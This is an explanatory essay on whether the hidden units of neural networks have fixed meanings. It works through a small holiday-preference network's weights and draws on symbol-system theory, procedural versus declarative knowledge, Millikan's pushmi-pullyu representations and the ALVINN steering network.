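# Do the hidden units of a neural network have fixed meanings?

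## How a feedforward network computes, and why its hidden units have no labels

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function made of many small, similar parts called units. Each unit combines some numbers into a single number, its activation. The units are arranged in layers. The input layer holds the numbers that describe a case, such as the brightness of every pixel in a photograph. The output layer holds the answer, and one or more layers of hidden units sit between them. In a feedforward network, numbers pass only from the input layer through the hidden layers to the output layer. Researchers have trained such networks to recognise faces and to pronounce written English, and today's chatbots use a related but more elaborate network, the transformer.

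The people who build a network decide what its inputs and outputs stand for, but nobody assigns meanings to its hidden units. Researchers in artificial intelligence and philosophers of mind have long disputed whether a hidden unit stands for anything and, if it does, whether its meaning stays the same. The question matters in practice because anyone who hopes to learn how a network reaches its answers by looking inside it has to say what the numbers there represent.

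The arithmetic itself is simple. Every connection between two units has a weight, a positive or negative number that multiplies whatever passes along the connection. The receiving unit adds up these products, adds one further number of its own, the bias, and puts the total through an activation function, f. For a hidden unit with inputs x1 to xn, weights w1 to wn and bias b:

H = f(b + w1·x1 + w2·x2 + … + wn·xn)

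A common choice for f is the sigmoid, f(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which maps any total to a number between 0 and 1. A total of 0 gives 0.5, a total of 2 gives 0.88, and a total of −5 gives 0.007. Many newer networks use the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive totals unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. The function must be nonlinear. Without this, extra layers would add nothing, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is just another weighted sum.

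The formula doesn't specify what the numbers represent. Gary Marcus (2001), in *Multilayer Perceptrons*, points out that even the labels on input and output units play no direct part in the computation. They matter indirectly, because they determine which numbers the programmer enters. A network will tend to treat the word "cat" like "cab" if the programmer encodes it by its sounds, and like "dog" if the programmer encodes it by traits such as being animate and four-legged. Hidden units don't have labels that matter even in this indirect way, because no programmer has to decide what to enter there.

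### How training sets the weights

The usual way to find good weights is backpropagation, which Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986) made famous in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*. Training starts with small random weights and a set of examples that each pair an input with the desired output. The program runs the network forward on an example and calculates each output unit's error by subtracting the actual value from the desired one. A hidden unit has no desired value, so the program works out how much it contributed to the output errors. It multiplies each output unit's error signal by the weight connecting the hidden unit to that output, adds up the results, and scales the sum by how sensitive the hidden unit is at its current activation. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism* explains this calculation in detail. The program then adjusts every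 weight slightly in the direction that reduces the output error and moves on to the next example, often for thousands of rounds.

So only the network's output can be judged correct or incorrect. The procedure has to determine when each hidden unit should be active, and Rumelhart and his co-authors concluded that this "amounts to deciding what these units should represent". Strictly, the procedure determines only when each unit is active. It is a further, contested claim that a unit represents something because it is active in some circumstances and not in others.

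One of their own networks illustrates the gap. It had to detect whether a row of six on-or-off inputs was symmetrical about its centre, using two hidden units. After 1,425 sweeps through the 64 possible rows, each hidden unit had weights of equal size and opposite sign for mirror-image positions. The weighted inputs from a symmetrical row therefore cancel to zero, and a negative bias keeps both hidden units off. Any other row switches on one of the two, which then suppresses the output. This mechanism is clear, but it is much less clear what either unit stands for. Each comes on for 28 of the 56 asymmetrical rows, the ones whose weighted sum happens to fall on its side of zero.

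Most of this carries over to the transformer, which *Transformers* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) calls the standard architecture for large language models. The teaching slides *Introduction to Transformers* (Jurafsky, Martin and Inkpen, 2025) describe it as "like a fancier feedforward network, but based on attention". Attention moves information between tokens, which are the words or word-pieces of a text. The feedforward layers in between process one token at a time (Rose-Hulman course slides, 2025). Within a single pass, the numbers still go only from lower layers to higher ones, from the text so far to a prediction of the next token. The loop is outside the network, in a program that appends the new token and runs the pass again. The one real difference is that attention recalculates for each text how much one token should count for another, whereas a plain feedforward network applies the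 same weights to every input.

### A network small enough to read

David Poole and Alan Mackworth's textbook, *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, gives a complete example, including the weights, in its *Neural Networks* section. The network predicts whether a certain person likes a holiday from five yes-or-no inputs: whether the holiday offers culture, requires a flight, is somewhere hot, has music, and has nature. The training data, listed under *Squashed Linear Functions*, cover 19 of the 32 possible combinations.

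The effect of flying makes hidden units necessary here. The person dislikes a holiday with none of the five features, but likes it if flying is added. The same person likes a holiday in a hot place with culture and nature, but dislikes it if flying is added. A single unit has only one weight for flying, which would have to be positive for the first pair of holidays and negative for the second. Poole and Mackworth fitted a single unit to the data and mention two holidays for which its output favors neither answer. With the rounded weights they print, the output is about 0.50 for all four holidays described here.

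With two hidden units between the inputs and the output, there are 15 numbers to learn. Training produced these, where each input is 1 for yes and 0 for no and f is the sigmoid:

H1 = f(1.63 − 2.0·Culture − 4.43·Fly + 2.5·Hot + 2.4·Music − 6.1·Nature)

H2 = f(−5.0 − 0.7·Culture + 3.0·Fly + 5.8·Hot + 2.0·Music − 1.7·Nature)

Likes = f(4.36 − 8.5·H1 − 8.8·H2)

When none of the inputs is true, their products with the weights are all zero, so each hidden unit receives only its bias. H1 is then f(1.63), or 0.84, and H2 is f(−5.0), or 0.01. The output unit has a bias of 4.36, to which H1 adds about −7.1 and H2 adds almost nothing. The output is therefore f(−2.8), or 0.06, which means the person will not like it. The same steps give the other rows below.

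| Holiday | H1 | H2 | Likes | The person's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing true | 0.84 | 0.01 | 0.06 | dislikes |
| Nature only | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.99 | likes |
| Fly only | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.94 | likes |
| Fly and Hot | 0.43 | 0.98 | 0.00 | dislikes |

The network gets all 19 training examples right, and its hidden units seem to show why. H1 is high when all the inputs are false and drops when the place has nature or involves a flight, so it could be labelled "neither nature nor flying". H2 rises sharply when the place is hot. On this reading, the person likes places that are not hot and either have nature or involve a flight.

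The labels can be tested with a rule from a course exercise at the University of British Columbia, in which students had to count any value above 0.5 as true and then write a logical formula for each hidden unit of a similar small network. Under that rule, "neither nature nor flying" agrees with H1 on 28 of the 32 inputs. It fails for culture alone, where the label is true but H1 is only 0.41. In the other three failures, the label is false but H1 is above 0.5. These are a flight with heat and music (0.89), the same three with culture (0.52), and heat, music and nature together (0.61). "Hot" does a little better for H2. It is wrong for heat with nature (0.29) and for heat with nature and culture (0.17), and a flight with music but no heat gives exactly 0.50.

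At least one of these exceptions is needed for a correct prediction, so they are not all noise around a true meaning. One of the 19 training holidays combines culture, heat and nature, and the person likes it. The network gives it 0.94 only because H2 stays low. If H2 had gone to 1, as its label suggests, the prediction would have been 0.01. The label "hot, unless there is nature and neither a flight nor music" is more accurate and fits every input except the one tie, but probably nobody had that concept before looking at the weights.

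Training did not use labels for the hidden units either. In the first row of the table, the output, Likes, is 0.06 and should be 0. H1 feeds into Likes with a negative weight, so backpropagation raises H1's bias, by about 0.0002 at Poole and Mackworth's learning rate of 0.05. The absence of nature and flights enters the calculation only as zeros, which leave H1's other weights unchanged.

Poole and Mackworth relate the example to the physical symbol system hypothesis, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon's proposal that intelligence rests on manipulating symbols, which have meaning because they designate things or processes. They write that neural networks may seem to challenge this hypothesis. The network learns what a hidden unit represents, and people can often find this meaning by looking inside the trained network, though they often cannot state it concisely. Still, Poole and Mackworth suggest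 that the computer arguably has an internal meaning, and can explain it by showing how examples map into the values of the hidden unit. The second edition, in *Neural Networks and Deep Learning*, adds another way to explain the meaning, which is to turn on one unit and simulate the rest of the network.

The two methods give rather different impressions of the holiday network. Mapping examples to values separates H1 from H2, as above, but turning the units on makes them look nearly alike, because either one keeps Likes close to 0. With H1 set to 1, Likes cannot rise above 0.02 whatever the value of H2, and with H2 set to 1, it cannot rise above 0.01 whatever the value of H1. The machine supplies a table of values, and a person who knows what the inputs stand for has to find the pattern in it, so it is also a stretch to say that the machine does the explaining.

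In the third edition (2023), Poole and Mackworth replace the holiday example with a smaller problem, "if x then y else z", and are more pessimistic. In *Feedforward Neural Networks* they first build a solution by hand, with one hidden unit for "x and y" and another for "not x, and z". Then they train a network of the same shape. One of its hidden units roughly matches the hand-built "x and y". The other is positive except when x is false and z is true, so it is close to the reverse of the second hand-built unit. They conclude that weights as easy to explain as the hand-built ones do not arise in practice, and that realistic problems have too many parameters for anyone even to try to explain them. The last claim is too strong, because many researchers do try. Their warning that different training runs can produce quite different weights, repeated from the second edition, is harder to dismiss.

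### Vehicle and content

Philosophers distinguish the vehicle of a representation, which is the thing that does the representing, from its content, which is what it represents. For the printed word "river", the vehicle is a pattern of ink and the content is a body of water. In the holiday network, the vehicle would be H1's activation, say 0.84, or the physical state of the computer that stores this number. The content, if there is any, might be that the holiday offers neither nature nor a flight.

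The three equations describe the vehicles completely but leave out their content, which closer inspection of the vehicles wouldn't reveal either. A single unit's activation has no intrinsic property that ties it to one content over another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism* makes this point when it contrasts single units with patterns spread over many units. For example, an activation of 0.84 would look the same in a network that predicts rain.

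Whether H1's activation means anything is a separate question from whether that meaning is fixed. H1 might mean "neither nature nor flying" in the run that Poole and Mackworth published and something else in the next run. One can even rewrite the published network so that H1 means the opposite, "nature or flying", while every prediction stays the same. Someone could also grant that H1's response to each of the 32 holidays never changes after training, but still think its activation is only an intermediate number in the calculation. A consistent response doesn't have to involve a concept, and few people would conclude that a doorbell has a concept of visitors because it rings whenever its button is pressed.

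## Designation: standing for a thing and standing for a process

The idea that symbols designate things or processes comes from Newell and Simon's *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*, a 1976 article based on their Turing Award lecture. Their definition of designation depends only on what the machine can do, not on understanding or a programmer's intentions, so one can try applying it to any machine, including a neural network.

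Newell and Simon describe a physical symbol system as a machine that contains symbols and expressions. Symbols are physical patterns, and expressions are structures of physically related symbols, such as symbols placed next to each other. The machine also has processes that create, modify, copy and destroy expressions, and it exists in a world that contains other objects. An expression designates an object if having the expression lets the machine "either affect the object itself or behave in ways dependent on the object". The machine can interpret an expression if the expression designates a process that the machine can carry out when given the expression.

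A symbol can designate a process as well as a thing, and a single spreadsheet formula can do both. In "=SUM(B2:B7)", the part "B2:B7" designates six cells, because the result depends on the numbers in them. "SUM" designates addition, and the spreadsheet program interprets it by adding.

Newell and Simon trace this idea of designation to list processing, a programming technique from 1956. In a passage quoted in the course notes *Lecture 2 Quotes*, they give the address of a location in computer memory as a clear physical example of a designating symbol. The address is only a number, but the machine can use it to get at whatever the location holds. According to the same notes, interpretation matters at least as much as designation, although it has drawn less comment. Interpretation lets a machine choose an action by producing the action's name and then carry out that action.

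A full symbol system must meet five further conditions. The most important here is that a symbol may designate any expression, so nothing about the symbol itself determines in advance what it stands for. The choice is free only for simple symbols. A spreadsheet user can name a block of cells "sales" or "x", but once the name is chosen, the names and their arrangement determine what "=SUM(sales)" refers to. The other four conditions are that the machine has expressions for every process it can perform, that it can create any expression and modify it in any way, that expressions last until something explicitly changes or deletes them, and that the machine can hold an essentially unlimited number of them.

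Unit H1 in the holiday network meets these conditions poorly. Its weights determine when it is active, and nobody can make it stand for "cheap" without changing them. Its activation lasts only until the network receives the next holiday. But if a single number can count as an expression, H1 satisfies the basic definition of designation, since the network's output depends, through H1, on whether the holiday has nature or a flight. *Lecture 2 Quotes* supports counting numbers as expressions, on the grounds that the definition does not require symbols to be discrete. By that standard, the metal strip in an old thermostat, which bends with the temperature, designates the temperature of the room. The basic definition therefore excludes very little. The five conditions are much stricter because they describe an entire machine, which Newell and Simon compare to a general-purpose computer.

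### Networks that fail the conditions

Newell and Simon hypothesized that a physical symbol system has the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action. If they were right, a network that is not a symbol system could never be generally intelligent. In *Is Distributed Connectionism Compatible with the Physical Symbol System Hypothesis?*, Derthick and Plaut (1986) examined several networks and found that some are physical symbol systems and others are not.

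They did not think that being made of units determines whether a network is a symbol system. If each unit has a clear meaning, then the formulas that connect the units also connect the meanings, and the network can be a symbol system. But in a distributed network, only a pattern over many units has a meaning in terms of the task. Each unit still follows an exact formula, but there may be no exact rule for how one meaningful pattern leads to another.

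David Touretzky and Geoffrey Hinton's distributed network from 1985 does qualify. It implements a production system, a program of if-then rules that act on a store of facts. Each rule has its own set of units, connected to the units for the facts that the rule matches, adds or deletes. An explanation in terms of rules therefore corresponds to something physical in the network. Derthick and Plaut considered this network simply symbolic and thought that a theory based on it might as well leave out the units.

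Their main example of failure is David Rumelhart and James McClelland's 1986 network for the past tense of English verbs. Its input units encode the sound of a present-tense form, such as "sing", and each unit stands for a small combination of sound features. A similar set of output units encodes the past tense. Training adjusts the connections between the two sets until the network produces "sang" for "sing" and adds "-ed" to regular verbs, including ones it was not trained on. Linguists usually describe this ability with a hierarchy of rules and exceptions, but the network has only connections through which each input feature supports some output features and inhibits others. No expression in it designates the process of adding "-ed", so it does not meet the condition that a symbol system has expressions for all its processes.

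Derthick and Plaut accepted that one can still describe the trained network as following the rules. This leaves room for a weaker version of the hypothesis, in which symbols explain intelligent behaviour but don't have to produce it. They thought that even this version fails while the network is learning. Like a child, the network moves gradually between stages, and several past-tense forms of a verb can compete. They conceded that a program with a very large number of tiny, interacting rules might reproduce this, but it would then be hard to say what any one rule was doing.

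The example also shows why failing the conditions is weak evidence that a network's units are meaningless. The input and output units of the past-tense network stand for sound features, because Rumelhart and McClelland assigned those features to them, but the network has no way to refer to its own operations. A hidden unit could likewise stand for a fact about the input in a network that falls well short of being a symbol system.

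A second argument concerns how much a network can store. Derthick and Plaut wrote that a non-symbolic network holds all the knowledge used in a process in a finite structure that does not separate control from data. Further training could add knowledge, but they regarded training as a change to the machine, not as part of its ordinary operation. Touretzky and Hinton's network avoids the limit by storing facts in the changing states of its memory units instead of in its weights. Derthick and Plaut concluded that "universality appears exactly when the division between control and data does", where universality means the ability to carry out any possible behaviour. No real computer has unlimited memory either, so the division is probably the more useful part of this argument. A chatbot has a similar division, since its fixed weights operate on the text so far as data.

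### Knowledge as data and knowledge as procedure

Researchers in artificial intelligence had already spent years arguing over that division. Some wanted to give machines declarative knowledge, written as statements that general reasoning programs could consult. Others preferred procedural knowledge, built into the programs themselves. Rapaport's reading list *Some References on the Procedural-Declarative Controversy* (2001) includes Terry Winograd's 1975 paper on the controversy and the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's essay on the difference between knowing how and knowing that.

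Winograd had used both in SHRDLU, a program that moved simulated blocks around a table in response to typed English. Its database held simple facts, such as that a certain block was red. Its knowledge of how to clear the top of a block was a procedure that checked whether anything was on the block, removed whatever it found, and checked again. In the 1975 paper, as quoted in a blog post, *Stanley on the Procedural/Declarative Distinction* (2012), Winograd wrote that many things we know "are best seen as procedures". He thought this was true of games and geometry proofs as well as moving blocks. Knowledge about how to use other knowledge was especially hard to state declaratively. It was possible in theory, but extremely difficult outside a particular process of reasoning.

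The post also reproduces an example from the psychologists Zoltan Dienes and Josef Perner. A program that is supposed to know that all men are mortal could store this as a general statement and consult it whenever it learns of a new human being. Or, instead of storing the statement, it could have a specialised procedure that marks every new human being as mortal. Both versions will record that Socrates is mortal. But if the program then learns of someone who is immortal, a general reasoning program can use the stored statement to infer that this individual isn't human. The specialised procedure can't support that inference, because it runs only when the program learns of a new human being.

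Philosophers disagree about how fundamental the difference is. In *Know How* (2011), Jason Stanley concluded that Winograd was distinguishing two ways of deriving knowledge, not two kinds of knowledge. The Socrates example fits this reading because both versions of the program end with the same true statement. *Stanley on the Procedural/Declarative Distinction* objects that a procedure can also end in a performance, such as building a stack of blocks, which is neither true nor false. The objection seems correct, and this possibility is more relevant to a hidden unit, which may only help produce an output.

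In *Cognizers' Innards and Connectionist Nets*, Abrahamsen (1993) defines a declarative representation as "a static encoding of knowledge" that serves as data for processes that do not themselves encode knowledge. A procedural representation embeds the knowledge in a process, and running that process is the only way to access it. Abrahamsen adds that a separate process can sometimes treat a procedure as data.

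Abrahamsen imagines a child called Paloma who uses her concepts of a head, an arm and a leg to work out a procedure for drawing a person. With practice the drawing becomes automatic. Its steps are now linked to one another and no longer to the concepts, so Paloma can only run through the whole procedure. Later, when a researcher asks her to draw a man who doesn't exist, she leaves out the left leg. Andy Clark and Annette Karmiloff-Smith, to whom Abrahamsen was replying, would say that Paloma's mind has recoded the procedure in a new, more explicit form. Abrahamsen suggests that Paloma may instead have gained a new process that uses the old concept of a leg to find the right place in the old procedure. She had no data to decide between the two accounts. But if hers is possible, the same item can go from being purely procedural to being available as data without changing, depending on what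 else the system can do.

Abrahamsen places neural networks on the procedural side because they merge knowledge with the process of accessing it. Distributed networks also merge the pieces of knowledge with one another, which helps them generalise and withstand damage. In the holiday network, for example, H1's weight of −4.43 for flying has an effect only when the calculation runs. No part of the network looks it up as a fact about flights.

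Some researchers went further and explained meaning itself in terms of procedures. In procedural semantics, which William Woods developed for question-answering programs and Philip Johnson-Laird took up in psychology, the meaning of a sentence is a procedure for answering, checking or obeying it. On this view, understanding a question about morning flights to Denver means having a program that searches the timetable for them. SHRDLU worked in much this way, turning the phrase "a red cube which supports a pyramid" into a small program for finding one.

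The philosopher Jerry Fodor attacked this approach in *Tom Swift and His Procedural Grandmother* (1978). Dennett (1991), in *Granny's Campaign for Safe Science*, describes its target as artificial intelligence in general and procedural semantics in particular. Fodor argued that turning a sentence into machine instructions only translates it into another language. The instructions concern the machine's own states, such as which number to move to which address. They don't explain how the word "chair" came to be about chairs. A defender could include tests that use a camera to recognise chairs, but doing so would conflate what a chair is with the evidence people use to identify one. Johnson-Laird replied in the same year, and Fodor answered him in 1979.

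Fodor's complaint also applies to Newell and Simon if one treats designation as a complete theory of meaning. *Lecture 2 Quotes* reproduces a passage in which Nils Nilsson, another pioneer of artificial intelligence, defended them. He pointed out that their definition assumes the machine's senses and means of acting will connect its symbols to objects whenever necessary. This reading is fair, but it leaves the connection unexplained. The holiday network has no senses and depends on a person to make the connection.

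### Three questions to ask of any item

"Declarative designation" here means standing for a thing, property or fact in a form that other processes can use as data. "Procedural designation" means standing for an operation or action, or only contributing to one. These are not established terms. Newell and Simon write of designation, and Abrahamsen writes of declarative and procedural representation.

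The procedural label covers both names of operations and parts of operations, which people easily confuse. "SUM" names an operation, and a program can store the name or pass it on without adding anything up. The metal strip in a thermostat is part of an operation rather than the name of one. So is H1, since no process looks it up to find out what to run.

Three questions help to place an item on one side or the other. The first, which comes from Abrahamsen's idea of knowledge as data, is whether several processes can read it. The second is whether it can be wrong. Millikan (1995) notes in *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations* that philosophers now generally accept that a theory of representation has to explain how misrepresentation is possible. The third is whether the item has uses apart from one fixed action. Ward (2026) argues that even a state that directs behaviour represents something only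 if it helps to bring about an outcome in a way that is separable from any particular behaviour. An address given to a taxi driver would pass this test, because it helps the driver get there by whichever streets are open, but a push on a swing would fail. Ward concludes that people should attribute representations of this kind much more sparingly.

| Item | Can several processes read it? | Can it be wrong? | Does it have uses apart from one fixed action? |
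|---|---|---|---|
| Database entry for a flight's departure time | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Compiled rule that marks new human beings as mortal | Not normally | Its results can be | No |
| Metal strip in a thermostat | No | Yes, given its purpose | No |
| Unit H1 in the holiday network | No | Only relative to a chosen label | No |

The database entry is clearly declarative. A booking site, an airport display and a crew-scheduling program can all read the departure time from it. If the flight leaves half an hour late, the entry is wrong. The entry doesn't have to cause anything to happen until a program reads it.

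It matters whether a program runs the compiled rule or reads it. Many programs may be able to run it, but running it only marks someone as mortal. A debugging tool can read the compiled code as data, which is the exception Abrahamsen allows. The rule can also add a false statement to the database. This raises the question of whether the rule itself is then false or merely a bad rule, which is close to what Stanley and his critic disagree about.

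The thermostat strip bends as the room cools and closes a switch that turns on the heating. If someone puts a lamp next to it, the strip stays warm and the heating stays off in a cold room. It is natural to call this an error only because people installed the strip to keep the room warm. It is also easy to give the strip another reader. With a pointer and a scale attached, it would also be a thermometer, and a person could use the reading to decide whether to put on a sweater. As with Paloma's drawing procedure, only the surroundings would differ.

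H1 feeds only the output unit, where it always pushes the prediction towards "dislikes". This could also change if someone added a second output that predicts the price the person would pay, and trained it to use the same two hidden units. In most larger networks, every hidden unit already feeds many units in the next layer. It is debatable whether these count as several processes or as parts of one calculation, and the answer affects how declarative a hidden unit looks.

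Unlike a prediction about the person's taste, H1 can be wrong only after someone has decided what it is supposed to indicate. Under the label "neither nature nor flying", it is sometimes wrong, but under a longer label that lists exactly the holidays for which H1 exceeds 0.5, it never is. Nothing in the network favours the short label over the long one.

### Representations that describe and direct at once

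Millikan describes a large class of cases in which the answers to the three questions don't go together, which makes the questions less useful. She starts with an example from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe. The same list of groceries can be used as a shopping list or as an inventory of what someone has bought. If the list and the bag don't match, the mistake is in the bag in the first case and in the list in the second. Millikan calls the first use directive and the second descriptive. She proposes that some representations are both at once, and calls them pushmi-pullyu representations, after the animal in the Doctor Dolittle stories that faces in two directions.

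A hen's food call is one of Millikan's simplest examples. The call brings the chicks to the food, so it works as an instruction to come and eat. It helps them only if there is food where the hen is calling, so it also works as a report that there is food. Millikan assumes that the call leads the chicks straight to running over, without their first forming a belief about the food, consulting a desire to eat, and working out what to do.

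Millikan considers such a call more primitive than a description or an instruction, rather than just the two joined together. To use a pure description, an animal must combine it with a goal, and to use a pure instruction, it must combine it with facts about its situation, so in both cases it must be able to draw inferences. A call that leads directly to action requires no inference, and Millikan therefore expects that beliefs and desires evolved later.

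The food call gets a mixed result on the three questions. It can be wrong, since a hen can call where there is no food. But the chicks use it in only one way, and no second process in them uses it as information about the world. Its content can therefore be true or false, like that of a database entry, but the chicks can't use it as general-purpose data. So the question "declarative or procedural?" doesn't always have one answer.

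Honeybee dances are a less clear case. A dance indicates where there is nectar and also where to fly. Some evidence suggests that it makes the other bees mark the place on an inner map. Millikan argues that the mark still both indicates where the nectar is and directs the bee there, as long as the bee uses it only to fly there. However, she mentions in a note that bees ignore a dance for a place where they have previously found a large body of water. They seem to be using the map for a second purpose, to check whether the dance is believable. If so, they have gone some way towards treating the location as data.

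Millikan applies the idea to people as well as animals. A person's intention to leave at noon helps make the person leave, and it also serves as a forecast when the person plans the afternoon. A chair who says "The meeting is adjourned" both ends the meeting and tells everyone that it is over. An intention can also be used in many other plans, so a representation that both describes and directs can still have several uses.

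Millikan's theory belongs to a school called teleosemantics, which explains content by biological function, meaning what a thing did in the past that accounts for its continued existence. Marc Artiga argues in *Teleosemantics and Pushmi-Pullyu Representations* that if simple representations both describe and direct, then the core claims of teleosemantics imply that all representations do. The category would then no longer separate a hen's call from a belief. This is more a problem for Millikan's explanation of content than for the example of the hen, which depends mainly on how the chicks use the call.

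H1 could be a very simple case of the same kind, if training can give a unit a function as natural selection gives one to a call. Its directive side is that a high activation pushes the prediction towards "dislikes". Its descriptive side, on Millikan's theory, is what must be true for the user of the representation to succeed when relying on it. Here the user is the output unit, which succeeds when the person does dislike the holiday. H1 would therefore mean something like "this person will dislike it", and so would H2. The label "neither nature nor flying" comes from looking at what makes H1 active, and nothing in Millikan's theory guarantees that the two methods will agree. Their results are harder to tell apart in ALVINN, a network that steered a vehicle, because the road's position in the camera image largely determines which way to turn the wheel.

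## A test case: were the hidden units of a steering network symbols?

ALVINN, short for Autonomous Land Vehicle In a Neural Network, steered a converted Chevrolet van, the Navlab, at Carnegie Mellon University. Dean Pomerleau, who built it, described it first in a 1988 conference paper, *ALVINN*, and later in his 1992 dissertation, *Neural Network Perception for Mobile Robot Guidance*. A dispute soon followed about whether such a network is symbolic. Herbert Simon thought it was, but Pomerleau thought this stretched Simon's own theory too far.

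Like the holiday network, ALVINN is a feedforward network with one hidden layer, but it has many more inputs. A program shrinks the image of the road ahead to 30 by 32 pixels and feeds each of the 960 pixels to its own input unit. The 1988 version also had inputs from a laser range finder, 29 hidden units and 45 outputs for steering. In *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, Pomerleau reduced the network to five hidden units and 30 outputs after finding that the van drove accurately with the simpler design. The dissertation version has only four hidden units, which leaves 3,994 weights and biases to learn.

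Each output unit stands for one steering direction, from a sharp left to a sharp right, with straight ahead in the middle. In 1988, the training target was a hill of activation across these units: 1.00 for the correct direction's unit, 0.89 for its neighbours on each side, 0.61, 0.32 and 0.10 for the next ones out, and 0 for the rest. At first, the van steered in the direction of the most active unit. Later versions used the centre of mass of the hill around that unit, which allows directions between those of two units. If units 10, 11 and 12, counting from the left, have activations of 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8, and the rest are at 0, the centre of mass is (10 × 0.5 + 11 × 1.0 + 12 × 0.8) ÷ 2.3, or about 11.1. The van then steers slightly to the right of unit 11's direction.

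Pomerleau trained the first version on 1,200 computer-generated road scenes. Later networks learned in about five minutes while a person drove the van, with the camera image as input and the person's steering as the desired output. Good drivers rarely show how to recover from a mistake, so the program also shifted and rotated each image in 14 ways, as if the van were out of position, and adjusted the steering direction to match.

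The network steered well. Over three runs on a 140-metre stretch of road at 5 miles per hour, it kept the van an average of 6.9 cm from the centre, compared with 5.7 cm when the person who had trained it drove. Other ALVINN networks drove at up to 55 miles per hour.

### What the hidden units responded to

Pomerleau drew each hidden unit's incoming weights as a picture with the same layout as the camera image, and its outgoing weights as a strip running from left to right. In a network trained on roads of one fixed width, a typical hidden unit has positive weights from a road-shaped region on the left of the image and positive weights to the outputs for a sharp left turn. When the road appears on the left, the unit becomes active and helps steer the van back towards the middle of the road.

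That description leaves out some details. The unit has negative weights from the middle of the road-shaped region, so the borders of the road count for more than its surface. It also responds slightly to a road just right of centre, and weakly supports a slight right turn. Another unit responds clearly to two roads, one slightly left and one slightly right of centre, and supports a slight turn in either direction. According to Pomerleau, units that detect one to three road positions were the most common kind in networks trained on roads of a fixed width.

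When the network was trained on roads of varying width, a typical unit instead detected only the left edge of the road and supported a wide range of steering directions. The position of one edge doesn't determine where the middle of the road is unless the width is known. Other units detected the right edge, and the two kinds together determined the direction. On multi-lane roads, the hidden units detected painted lines. Pomerleau wrote in the abstract of the 1988 paper that the representation "differs dramatically" between training conditions, and regarded this as an advantage because the data, not the programmer, determined which parts of an image mattered.

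Pomerleau trained one network on a poorly defined dirt road with a ditch along its right side. The network drove well in that direction, but when the van came back the other way, with the ditch on its left, it swerved from side to side. Analysis showed that the network's hidden units detected the road only weakly and relied heavily on the ditch.

These findings rest largely on one researcher's reading of pictures of weights, and Pomerleau admitted that the readings were rough. The left-edge unit, for instance, had large weights from the far right of the image that didn't fit the explanation. To get beyond such readings, Pomerleau developed hidden unit sensitivity analysis, which is also the subject of Pomerleau and Touretzky (1993), *Understanding Neural Network Internal Representations through Hidden Unit Sensitivity Analysis*. In the dissertation, Pomerleau showed a network road images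 that varied systematically in the road's position and orientation. For each image, he recorded a hidden unit's activation and calculated how much it helped the output unit for the correct direction:

contribution = activation of the hidden unit × its weight to the correct output unit

Activations in this network range from −1 to 1, so a unit with a negative activation can support an output if its weight to that output is also negative. One unit that mainly supported left turns had negative weights to the outputs for driving straight ahead. When the correct direction was straight ahead, the unit's activation was negative too, so it increased those outputs. The unit therefore supported left turns when its activation was positive and driving straight when its activation was strongly negative.

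In another network, two of the four hidden units were crucial for keeping off an incorrect output 15 places away from the correct one. Pomerleau found this by calculating their effect on that output. Their effect on the correct output had made them seem only harmful, since they inhibited it for almost every road. One of the two was active for a wide range of road images, and Pomerleau found that this pattern of activity gave little idea of what the unit did.

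### The argument that the network is symbolic

In *Situated Action*, Vera and Simon (1993) mainly argued against a group of views, known as situated action, on which people respond to everyday situations fairly directly, with little or no use of internal symbols and plans. They argued that the robots and programs built on these views use symbols anyway, and that openly symbolic systems can also cope with a changing environment.

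The Navlab was one of their examples of a symbolic system. In one configuration, a neural network followed the road while other programs kept a map, planned a route and took control when the van had to choose where to go. It is easy to agree that the map and the route planner are symbolic. The claim about the network appears only in a footnote, where Vera and Simon write that they believe it to be symbolic but will not discuss the issue. The rest of their article supplies most of an argument, which runs roughly as follows:

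1. A symbol is a pattern that designates something, in much the sense that Newell and Simon gave the word.
2. It doesn't matter what the pattern is made of. The activation of a neuron can be a symbol just as well as a tiny magnetic field can.
3. To follow a bend, a driver has to turn a complicated image into a simple pattern that stands for the bend. That pattern then has to trigger another one that stands for an action. Vera and Simon write the connection as a rule: "If the road curves to the left—turn to the left."
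4. ALVINN's hidden units and output units hold patterns of these two kinds.
5. The network is therefore symbolic.

Vera and Simon assert the first three steps, although the third is about a human driver. The fourth is not in their article, but Pomerleau's pictures of weights make it plausible, at least for the units that detect roads.

The first step is the weak one, because Vera and Simon elsewhere require more than designation. In explaining what they mean by a pattern, they say that one of the system's processes must be able to compare two patterns and act on whether they are alike or different. ALVINN has no process that compares one hidden activation with another. They also keep Newell and Simon's condition that a symbol system can store and modify its expressions, whereas ALVINN stores nothing from one image to the next. The nearest thing to a memory was a single unit in the 1988 version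 that indicated whether the road was lighter or darker than its surroundings. The program fed this unit's output back in with the next image. Pomerleau later removed the unit because the network drove accurately without it.

So the argument may show that ALVINN contains symbols in a thin sense, but it doesn't show that ALVINN is a physical symbol system. The footnote conflates the two claims by calling the network "symbolic". Vera and Simon needed only the weaker claim for their main purpose. Even a simple road follower has internal states that vary with the road and guide the steering, which is a fair reply to anyone who holds that skilled action involves no internal representation.

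### The argument that it is not

Greeno and Moore's *Situativity and Symbols* (1993) was one of several responses. It appeared in the same issue of *Cognitive Science* and discussed ALVINN, among other things. Another response, Clancey's *Situated Action* (1993), accused the symbolic approach of a category error. Clancey wrote that situated cognition research rejects the hypothesis that structures and processes in the nervous system are similar in kind to the symbols people create.

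A year later, Pomerleau replied with David Touretzky, who had supervised his dissertation. In the abstract of *Reconstructing physical symbol systems*, Touretzky and Pomerleau (1994) accuse Vera and Simon of forcing ALVINN into an "already bulging symbolist tent" and so bursting the seams of the physical symbol system hypothesis. Touretzky and Pomerleau promise another view of representation in neural networks and a reconstruction of the hypothesis. They therefore did not dispute that networks represent things, but objected to counting ALVINN as evidence for a theory about symbols. Vera and Simon published a reply in the same year.

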